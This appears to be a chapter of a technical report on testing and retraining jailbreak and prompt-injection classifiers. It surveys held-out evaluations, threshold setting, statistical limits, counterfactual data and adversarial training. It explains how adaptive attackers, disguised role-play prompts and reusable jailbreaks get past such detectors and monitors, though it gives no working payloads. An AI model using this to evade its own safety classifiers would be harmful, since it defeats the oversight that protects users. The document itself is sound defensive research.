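Even a new attack strategy can resemble the training data if the same team collected and formatted both for the same dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) removes this advantage by holding out entire datasets. The study combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and ordinary questions.

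The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's activations. Fomin measured them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, shuffling the datasets together, training the probe on four-fifths of the prompts and testing it on the rest, and rotating until every prompt had been tested. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996, which means that the probe ranked an attack below a benign prompt in about one pair in 250. Fomin then trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, or about one pair in 11 ranked wrongly.

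The AUC fell at least as much on two of the three other models, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Gemma-3-27B, it fell from 0.999 to 0.920.

Results on individual datasets varied widely around these averages. With HarmBench held out, the Llama probe caught only 42.8% of its harmful requests. With InjecAgent held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, but the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. False positive rates also varied. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of one collection of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of the Enron business emails, which researchers often use as harmless text.

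Fomin's method may exaggerate the fall in AUC because it calculates a single figure from the pooled scores of 17 separately trained probes (two similar datasets counted as one). If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell on all six datasets that had their own official test sets, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points.

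### Dataset shortcuts and the remedies that failed

Fomin's explanation begins with the makeup of the datasets, six of which contain only attacks and five of which contain only harmless prompts. A probe that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label thousands of prompts correctly without learning anything about attacks. Such shortcuts were easy to find, because a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 96.6% of the time.

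To look for shortcuts inside the probe, Fomin broke the activations into features that are easier to interpret and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. Write wⱼ for the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ for its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A value near 1 means that the feature matters whichever dataset is removed. A value near 0 means that its weight comes from one dataset, and a negative value means that removing a dataset reverses what the feature indicates. One feature that looked like a good sign of an attack kept only 3% of its weight when one of the datasets was removed. Fomin counted every feature below 0.5 as a shortcut and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted, or 28%. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with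 a cut-off of 0.7.

Shortcuts may not explain the lower scores, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. One penalised the probe during training for information that identified the dataset. Others gave different weights to datasets, attack categories or classes, or deleted the shortcut features. The best remedy raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 percentage points.

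One failed remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, and overall it fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to identify attacks too, so deleting it also removes information about attacks. Adding data from new sources may be more promising, but none of the seven remedies did this.

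*When Benchmarks Lie* is a workshop paper, and Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The main finding does little to promote the company, since it counts against the paper's own probes, but the paper also reports that those probes beat rival products on several kinds of attack. A fine-tuned guard may behave differently from a linear probe. Fomin has published the code, so a developer can run the test on another classifier.

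Holding out one dataset may be too easy a test if a similar one remains in the training data. When Fomin held out all harmful-request datasets together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

The test should also use harmless examples held out from training. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, held out one source of attacks and one source of harmless text together, giving 24 combinations from six attack sources and four harmless ones. Narendra admitted a source only if no more than 5% of its prompts shared a run of 13 words with the other sources and no more than 5% were close paraphrases. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors that monitor an agent's activity on a computer. It holds out each attack family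 along with harmless sessions from the same machines, so that a detector cannot succeed by recognising the machine.

### Public benchmarks and newly written attacks

Developers often cannot know which datasets someone else's guard was trained on, so a public benchmark may not be held out. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones.

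Comparing scores on the published and new prompts is misleading for some of the other guards. More than a third of the published prompts were harmless, while nearly all of the new ones counted as harmful, so a guard that lets almost everything through would score much higher on the published set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only 21.8% of all harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of all harmful prompts, so the mix of prompts cannot explain most of the fall in its score.

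Young could not determine whether Qwen3Guard had been trained on the published prompts or whether the new ones were harder. The new prompts also came from the study itself, and some of them, such as a question about what protects a company against social engineering, could come from an honest employee. A developer should still write some new attacks for every release and keep them private, but have other people check the labels.

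### Setting the threshold on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors under conditions closer to deployment. Four read a language model's internal signals, and the fifth is a simple one that looks for improbable text. The tests covered four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

One study set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

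When the researchers set the thresholds on real prompts instead, false positives fell to about 5%, but MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 across the twelve families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%. MTK had caught about four in ten of those attacks only with thresholds that also blocked far too many ordinary users.

Under a stricter limit of 1%, the detectors caught even fewer attacks. No detector that used internal signals caught more than 41.6% on average. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 17.4%, despite an average AUC of 0.962.

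A classifier can have a high AUC for a family of attacks and still detect few of them. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts. The AUC for that family is 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts lies above the other 95%, so the classifier misses every attack. MTK came close to this on Llama-3, where one family had an AUC of 0.918 and a detection rate of 0.2%. On Llama-2, detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the share of harmless prompts flagged increased from 5.4% to 7.6%.

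MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples, so it can be updated by changing that set. The researchers also tested such a change, replacing 200 of the 800 harmful examples with ones shaped like the attack family that MTK was missing. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for the targeted family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others.

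A fine-tuned guard uses new examples differently, so these figures do not predict what retraining will do. They do support reporting each attack family separately, since an average can rise while protection against an older attack disappears. The tests also covered only published attacks that had not been adjusted to beat the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### How many tests are enough

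A service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day and has a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

of them every day. If an update raises the rate to 0.12%, it blocks another 2,000. A test with 10,000 harmless prompts would show about 10 false positives before the update and 12 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million prompts the numbers would be about 1,000 and 1,200, and the increase would be clear. A developer who may store traffic can run the old and new classifiers on the same million prompts and have people read only a sample of those on which the two disagree.

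Missed attacks need a similar calculation. Suppose that a classifier catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

If the classifier misses none of 300 test attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

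Independence is hard to achieve with synthetic data. If the 300 attacks are variants of 15 observed examples, and variants of the same example always succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 15 tests, and the limit is 18% instead of 1%. Real variants fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* groups sessions that come from the same attack before estimating the uncertainty, and the developer can do the same with variants of one example.

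Claims about new strategies are based on the smallest samples. If a developer holds out five strategies and the classifier catches every one, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of 45% on strategies of that kind. That figure also assumes that the five are a random sample of what attackers will try, which they are not. Testing thousands of variants per strategy would make each result more precise, but the sample would still contain only five strategies.

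### Later attacks and live monitoring

Splitting the data by date comes closer to what a developer faces after release. The developer trains on attacks found before a cutoff date and tests on those found afterwards, as Piet's team did when they measured how an unchanged detector's performance declined over nine months. Each variant has to take the date of the attack it was based on, so a variant written in June from an April attack is dated April.

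The developer can continue the test after release with little extra work by recording how the current classifier scores each newly confirmed attack before adding it to the training data. These attacks should come from bug bounties or checks of past responses rather than from the classifier's own alerts, which omit the attacks it missed.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose an automatic warning for the same purpose. Their monitor, Persist-3, compares the main model's internal response to each attack prompt with examples from every known source of attacks. If n stored examples come from one source and m of them are at least as unusual for that source as the new prompt, the prompt gets the value

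p = (m + 1) / (n + 1).

A small p means the source is a poor match. For each source, the monitor averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the best match, and raises an alarm when that average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, meaning no known source matches the recent prompts well.

In the researchers' tests, Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version using the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either monitor to an existing defence increased the share of successful jailbreaks sent to stricter review before the model answered by 7 to 10 percentage points. The method works best when consecutive prompts come from one source, because a mixture of two known sources can also set off the alarm. On a busy service, a developer would probably have to run it separately for each account.

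### People who attack the updated system

Every test so far uses attacks that exist before the update, so none measures how well the classifier would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. According to Fomin, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attacks could defeat twelve recent defences, and argued that fixed tests had made such defences look stronger than they were. Developers therefore need to have people attack the retrained system itself, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers.

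The testers should attack the exact version the developer plans to release, with the same threshold and surrounding software. They should also know how the update works and which attack prompted it, since attackers may find out. To see whether the update made attacks harder to find, the developer should give testers equal time with the old and new systems. The developer should also vary which system testers attack first, because people improve with practice.

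A result of zero successful attacks also needs an upper limit on the discovery rate. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, and discoveries come at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours. The rate is unlikely to be steady, though, because one good idea can quickly lead to several attacks.

The attacks that testers find become new observed examples. Once the developer trains on them, they no longer count as unseen, and the next release needs new ones for testing. A test set also stops being unseen, though less obviously, when a developer consults it repeatedly while adjusting the classifier.

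### Release checklist

For an urgent patch, the developer can complete the first seven steps before release and the last three soon afterwards.

1. Freeze the classifier, its threshold and the surrounding software, and test that version.
2. Check that no observed example has variants in both the training set and the test set, and that the test payloads are new.
3. Set the threshold on recent harmless prompts from real users, then measure the false positive rate on a separate sample.
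4. Multiply that rate by daily traffic and decide whether the service can accept the number of people it would block.
5. Compare the old and new classifiers on new payloads and unseen variants at the same false positive rate.
6. Report detection separately for each earlier attack, and investigate any that has fallen.
7. Beside each miss rate, give the number of independent sources and the highest rate that the test still allows.
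8. Test the training method on held-out strategies and datasets, and name the closest material left in training.
9. Have people attack the released version for a fixed number of hours, and record what they knew and what they found.
10. Score each newly confirmed attack before training on it, and keep the previous version ready in case the update has to come out.

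## When examples near a known attack fail to cover new ones

Training on variants of the museum attack relies on the local-neighbourhood assumption, which is that future attacks lie close to observed examples and that inputs close to an example share its label. The training won't protect against attacks that don't resemble the museum attack, and it will teach the classifier to block harmless prompts that do. The assumption often holds. For example, the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed slowly enough for a classifier to follow them from week to week. But it can fail in several ways, and an attacker who knows how the developer trains the classifier has a reason to look for them.

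### Training on a neighbourhood

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, gave this kind of training a mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss on the n training examples. Vicinal risk minimisation surrounds each example with a distribution of similar inputs and looks for the classifier f that minimises

R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x).

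Here yᵢ is the label of training example xᵢ, and Pᵢ is the distribution of inputs x around that example, called its vicinity. The loss ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) is high when the classifier's answer for x disagrees with yᵢ. The integral averages the loss over the vicinity, and the sum, divided by n, averages that over the examples. The label inside the integral is always yᵢ, so every input in the vicinity gets the original example's label, even if that label is wrong for it.

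Adding synthetic training examples is a special case of replacing each example with a distribution. If a developer adds enough shifted and rotated copies of images of handwritten characters, the copies of each image approximate a distribution that varies most in ways that should not affect the label.

Proliferation works in the same way, with the generator supplying the distribution. If it writes m variants xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₘ of each observed example, the developer minimises

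(1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ), yᵢ),

which approximates the formula above. For a single observed museum attack, n is 1, yᵢ is "harmful" and m might be 1,000. Nobody writes down Pᵢ. It depends on the instructions to the generator and on the generator's habits. An instruction to keep the strategy and change the payload gives a distribution that is wide across harmful requests and narrow across disguises.

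Raising m makes the approximation more accurate but leaves Pᵢ unchanged. If the generator never drops the museum guide, every attack will include one, even in a million variants.

The width of the vicinity matters most when examples are scarce. Chapelle and colleagues placed a bell-shaped distribution around each example in a medical dataset. They compared one best width for all examples with individual widths, which were larger where an example's five nearest neighbours were far away. With 10 training examples, individual widths cut the error from 10.8% to 9.6%, and with 80 they cut it from 3.9% to 3.7%. A developer who has observed only one attack has no neighbouring attacks to estimate a width from, and has to guess how far the next attack will differ from the first.

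A poor guess does less harm if the classifier is simple. A very flexible classifier can fit whatever vicinities the developer gives it, so it depends more on how realistic they are. This may be another advantage of low-rank updates.

### Similar wording, different function

A vicinity presupposes some measure of distance. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) defines it as every input x for which

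d(x, xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ,

where d is a chosen distance and rᵢ is a radius. For prompts, d might count changed words or compare embeddings. Neither choice measures what a prompt would make the model do. Consider three prompts:

[the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMFUL REQUEST A]

[the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMLESS QUESTION]

[the model hosts a radio quiz] + [HARMFUL REQUEST A]

The two museum prompts may share nearly all their words, but only one is an attack. The radio quiz shares few words with the museum attack but would draw the same harmful answer. Embeddings handle synonyms better than word counts, but when a long role-play contains a short request, the embedding may mostly reflect the role-play.

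A better distance might solve this, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that constructing an ideal one is as hard as solving the whole classification task. The paper defines an ideal distance as one where, for any input x, every input with the same correct label is closer to x than any input with a different label.

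Suppose a developer had such a distance, along with one known attack and one known harmless prompt. Any new attack would be closer to the known attack, and any new harmless prompt would be closer to the known harmless one. The developer could therefore classify every new prompt correctly by checking which of the two was closer, without training a classifier.

Distance between embeddings is evidently a useful measure of closeness, though an imperfect one. But the developer can't expect any measure to make the local-neighbourhood assumption true everywhere. For example, the self-trained classifier of Piet and colleagues missed most GCG prompts, although these had the same purpose as the jailbreaks it was trained on.

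### Small edits that change the correct label

With an imperfect distance measure, no radius is right. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an input a different correct label. A classifier trained to keep its answer for changes smaller than ε* may still miss attacks that lie further away. If the developer uses a radius larger than ε*, the vicinity contains inputs with a different correct label, and training teaches the classifier to get them wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier ignores differences that should change its answer.

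In one example using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into something that people read as a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still label it a 3.

The developers of one classifier had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no attacker could change its answer by altering each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to change which digit a person would see. For 88% of these images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50 images, about what random guessing would achieve. On 100 program-edited images, it agreed with them 63% of the time, though the paper's introduction says 60%.

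The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the classifier's answer would stay the same. People had assumed that the correct answer would stay the same too.

Other defended classifiers had the same weakness. When the program's edits stayed within the same limit of 0.4 but changed what people saw, an undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended classifier, agreed with them only 8% of the time, although it scored 60% accuracy on standard tests with changes of that size. The researchers also trained a series of classifiers to resist changes of different sizes, and those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

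The standard test images did not reveal any of this because they were tidy and centred. Among them, even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A safety developer can make the same mistake by testing a retrained classifier on museum attacks and ordinary traffic but not on harmless museum prompts.

These experiments used only images of digits, and prompts have no equivalent of pixel brightness, so the percentages do not apply to text. But the effect seems to occur in text too. For example, Li and Liu's synthetic attacks made their detector flag more harmless sentences containing trigger words.

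### Edits teach only the features they change

Harmless counterparts are meant to correct excessive invariance by showing the classifier small changes that alter the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested this idea with film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to turn positive reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. For example, an editor might change "worst" to "wildest" and a rating from 3 stars to 8.

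A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews it had not seen but only 55.7% of edited ones, where guessing would give about 50%. When trained only on edited reviews, it classified 89.1% of edited reviews correctly but only 62.5% of originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. The network had been using clues such as a film's genre, which the editors did not change, and those clues became useless when it trained on both versions of each review.

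This supports pairing attacks with harmless counterparts, but the same editors, following the same instructions, produced the edited reviews for both training and testing. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) tests classifiers on a different kind of edit from the one they trained on. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first sentence says that two children are eating pizza, "the two children are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence creates a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". Training only on changed verbs doesn't teach a classifier to use the number.

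A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that two features, r₁ and r₂, help determine the label, while a third, s, is only correlated with the label in the training data. If editors change only r₁ to flip the label, both r₂ and s stay the same, so the edits make r₂ appear as irrelevant as s. In the case Joshi and He work out, training on such edits gives a larger error than training without them unless r₁ carries more than about 77% of the useful signal.

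They then trained a language model on one set of 1,400 examples at a time. Each edited set was half original sentences and half edits of one type. The table shows the accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Edit used in the test | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on inserted words | Trained on replaced phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
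| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.8% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Changed quantities | 74.4% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| Deleted words | 65.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

Training on inserted words helped the model with inserted and deleted words but made it worse at everything else. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with several of the others.

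Edits can also introduce misleading clues. Editors often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", and models trained on the edited data relied more on negation as a sign of contradiction. On a test designed to expose this reliance, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

A safety developer should vary how the counterparts differ from the attack. If every counterpart to the museum attack replaces the name of a dangerous substance with the name of a safe one, the classifier can separate the pairs by learning a list of names, and it may miss a request that describes the substance in other words. Some counterparts should keep the subject and change what the user wants to know about it, and others should change how much practical detail the answer would contain. The developer should also check whether the generator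 adds the same reassuring phrase to most harmless counterparts, because the classifier could learn to treat the phrase as a sign that a request is harmless.

### When the generator and the attacker write differently

Even with correct labels and varied edits, the classifier trains on what the generator writes and then faces what attackers write. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this general problem, taking as one example a spam filter that has to work for a new user. They proved that

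ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

leaving out a further term for the error from estimating d on finite samples. The classifier is h. S is the source distribution, which here means the synthetic training data, and T is the target distribution, which means the prompts that arrive after release. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on each.

The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of this type, between how often the pair disagrees on inputs from S and how often it disagrees on inputs from T. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier of this type could achieve. If no such classifier can do well on both, training on S can't be expected to work for T.

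Suppose a retrained classifier has an error rate of 1% on synthetic data, d is 0.3 and λ is 2%. The upper bound on its error rate on real prompts is then 1% + 15% + 2% = 18%, but the true rate could be much lower.

A developer can get a rough idea of the divergence by training another classifier to tell synthetic prompts from real ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that, for a simpler version of the divergence and equal samples from both distributions, the estimate is

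2(1 − 2e),

where e is the lowest error rate that such a classifier can achieve. If it can't do better than guessing, e is 0.5 and the divergence is 0. If it is right 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.6, and half of that already raises the ceiling by 80 percentage points. The divergence in the main bound is normally at least as large, so the ceiling would be useless.

That result would mean that good performance on synthetic data is weak evidence of good performance on real attacks, and that the generator's style needs attention. It would not prove that the safety classifier fails, because the separating classifier may have relied on an unimportant difference, such as the generator's tendency to produce tidy paragraphs.

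For a safety classifier, a more serious problem than the bound's looseness is that it can't be computed in advance. Measuring the divergence requires a sample from T, which includes attacks that nobody has written yet, and estimating λ requires correct labels for that sample. A developer who already had several hundred labelled future attacks would train on them rather than use them to estimate the bound.

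The proof also treats T as fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker changes T after seeing how the classifier behaves. The inequality remains true for the new T, but the developer's measurement of the divergence is out of date. In the extreme case, the attacker sends only prompts that the classifier misses, so ε_T(h) is 100%. If the error on synthetic data is still 1%, the other two terms must add up to at least 99 percentage points, which no measurement before release would have shown.

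The same paper is more helpful on what to do once a few real attacks arrive. It analyses training that minimises

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples).

The possible gap between this weighted error and the true target error shrinks in proportion to 1 − α. With 20 real attacks and 1,000 variants, weighting all examples equally makes α about 0.02, so the real attacks have little influence. Setting α to 1 would discard the variants and leave only 20 examples, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. On an opinion classification task, an intermediate α did better than weighting all examples equally or using only one kind of data. Developers who have been pooling real attacks and variants could try counting each real attack several times, then check the effect on real attacks held out of training.

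### An attacker needs only one miss

Error rates are averages, and an attacker is not looking for an average prompt. If a classifier misses a share p of variants and an attacker makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. A classifier that catches 99% of variants may therefore score very well in testing and still let a persistent attacker through within an afternoon.

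Real attempts are rarely independent, and the dependence can help either side. Suppose the 1% average arises because the classifier misses every prompt that uses 1% of attack strategies and catches every prompt that uses the rest. An attacker who makes all 100 attempts with one randomly chosen strategy has a 1% chance of success, because the attempts all succeed or all fail together. Spreading the attempts over ten strategies raises the chance to about 10%, and using a new strategy each time brings it back to 63%.

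An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed. For example, the chance of success might be 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on, as the attacker works out what the classifier reacts to. The chance of at least one success would then be 43% after ten attempts and 90% after 20, compared with about 10% and 18% if every attempt had a 1% chance.

An attacker who finds a prompt that the classifier misses will use it again and may share it, so later attempts will mostly succeed. If half of the attackers switch to that prompt, the classifier's average miss rate on live attacks can rise from 1% to 50%, even though the classifier has not changed.

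The 1% may also be too low, because the developer measured it on the generator's variants. If attackers use disguises that the generator seldom writes, they may have a much better chance even on their first attempt.

### How long it takes to find a failure

Before anyone used proliferation against jailbreaks, Redwood Research tried to train a classifier that would have no exploitable misses. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used an artificial task that ordinary people could judge. A language model was given three sentences of a story and generated the next one. The classifier had to block any sentence that described further injury to a character, and the researchers treated each miss as if it were a catastrophe.

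They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story fragments. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the results to the training data each time:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and submitted those that the classifier scored as almost certainly safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted, which gave 12,514 training examples.
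3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, listing first the ones that would lower the score most. This gave 4,904 training examples.

The paraphrasing round, an early technique similar to proliferation, shows how searching for examples that a classifier misses can turn up wrongly labelled ones. Human labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the examples from the contractors' first round. A paraphrase can get past an injury classifier because it no longer describes an injury. People labelled every paraphrase, so these cases did no harm. A pipeline that copied the label from the source would have trained the classifier to treat thousands of harmless passages as injurious.

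The researchers measured how long a contractor took to defeat each classifier. With the tool, the average time per failure rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 minutes for the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the uncertainty range for the last figure is 31 to 67 minutes. All the classifiers were trained on the same number of examples, so the improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

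The classifiers performed almost identically on ordinary text. Each missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages, including the classifier that had no adversarial training. An attacker picking such passages at random would need about 1,200 attempts to find one that the final classifier missed, yet a contractor with the tool could make one in 26 minutes. The ordinary test did not show that adversarial training had doubled the time a contractor needed, or that failures were still so easy to find.

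To reach the low miss rate, the classifiers also had to reject about a quarter of the harmless passages. A story generator can write another sentence when the classifier rejects one, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be of little use.

Attacks that defeated the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the beginning, and three rounds of attacks had not exposed them. They seemed less serious, since contractors often got past the final classifier only with passages where the injury was implied or ambiguous. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different ideas about where to look, they found failures involving direct injury, so the classifier's apparent robustness depended partly on who was attacking it.

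### Would a broader generator be enough?

The evidence partly supports making the generator write more varied examples to fill the gaps that narrow variants leave. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on a different collection of sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with jailbreaks, where varied disguises worked much better than simple rewrites.

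Larger edits can also work better than minimal ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite film reviews more freely while reversing their sentiment. In some settings, training on these rewrites gave better results than training on edits people made by hand, both on similar text and on text from other sources.

But more synthetic data does not always add variety. Joshi and He found that edited examples worked better than ordinary ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more data, ordinary examples worked better, apparently because people kept making the same kinds of edit. Similarly, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of new ordinary ones, and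 that the improvement coincided with a wider range of word sequences.

The closest equivalent of an ordinary example here is a real attack from a new source. If checking 50 synthetic variants takes as long as investigating one unfamiliar bug report, the report may well be the better use of time. But developers can't get new real attacks on demand, so synthetic data remains valuable in the days after an attack is discovered.

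A broader generator also makes label errors more likely, because its examples are more likely to cross the boundary where the correct label changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work take a more selective approach and generate synthetic data to teach the classifier exactly where that boundary lies. For the museum attack, this would mean writing pairs of harmful and harmless requests that become steadily more alike, and having people label the closest pairs.

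Developers can ask a generator for more roles, formats and languages because they know attackers might change these. But however many examples it generates, they won't cover an attack that relies on a kind of change nobody has thought of.

### Would a searching opponent find the gaps?

A developer can instead have an adversary search for attacks the classifier misses, then train the classifier on them. This targets the classifier's weaknesses, which the generator doesn't do. Redwood's experiment is evidence that this approach helps, and the improvement carried over to attacks made without the experiment's attack tool.

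Even after three rounds of search, a contractor using the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from about 37. The search was limited to what contractors tended to find with that tool. The researchers also tried to train a language model as a faster attacker, but did not succeed. Later teams have trained attackers successfully, though these can learn to write mislabelled examples or keep using the same disguise.

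A classifier that withstands one attacker may still fail against the next. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, including some trained on known attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Developers should still train against an attacker that searches for inputs the classifier misses, because this removes the misses that are easiest to find. But they should not treat the attacker's failure to find more as evidence that none are left.

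### Judging the answer instead of the disguise

The museum guide, the radio quiz and an encoded message look different, but all three are attempts to get the same harmful answer. A classifier that checks the answer doesn't have to recognise each kind of prompt. Because prompts that are far apart can produce answers that are close together, examples of harmful answers cover many attacks that nobody has observed.

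This is the strongest of the replies, because the classifier has to generalise across the answers that must be blocked instead of the disguises that people invent. Developers can predict those answers more easily, since an answer must contain particular information to be useful. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, as their output classifier caught unfamiliar attacks better than familiar ones.

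Attackers can disguise answers too, so Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that reads the prompt as well as the answer. Including the prompt reintroduces some of the variety of disguises, but it can also help the classifier interpret the answer.

Some harm isn't visible in any single answer. A person can ask ten harmless-looking questions and combine the results, or ask for information that is dangerous only because of what they plan to do with it. The proof about distances also applies to answers, so no measure of similarity will put every harmful answer closer to other harmful answers than to harmless ones. An output classifier therefore still needs harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a safety manual that covers the same chemicals as a harmful recipe.

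### Raising the attacker's cost

A classifier with gaps can still be useful if the gaps take long enough to find. Redwood's measure, the time per failure, reflects this difficulty better than a miss rate does. To make the times comparable, the researchers gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier every day without saying which one it was. A developer could use the same design to test whether an update has made attacks harder to find.

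The effort an attack requires grows quickly when the classifier works alongside other measures. Suppose a service closes an account after 20 blocked attacks and that attempts are independent. With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has about an 18% chance of success per account and will use five or six accounts on average. If retraining lowers the miss rate to 0.25%, the chance falls to about 5% and the average rises to about 20 accounts. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer accounts, but the blocked attempts give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

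This argument assumes that the attacker has to repeat the work for each harmful answer, but one person can find a reusable jailbreak and many can use it. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find and people use it 180 times, each harmful answer takes about 13 minutes of work. If the developer patches it after 20 uses, each takes two hours. Training on variants of the discovered attack therefore helps even when it does nothing against the next one, because the attacker has to search again.

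## Augmenting training data for reward models

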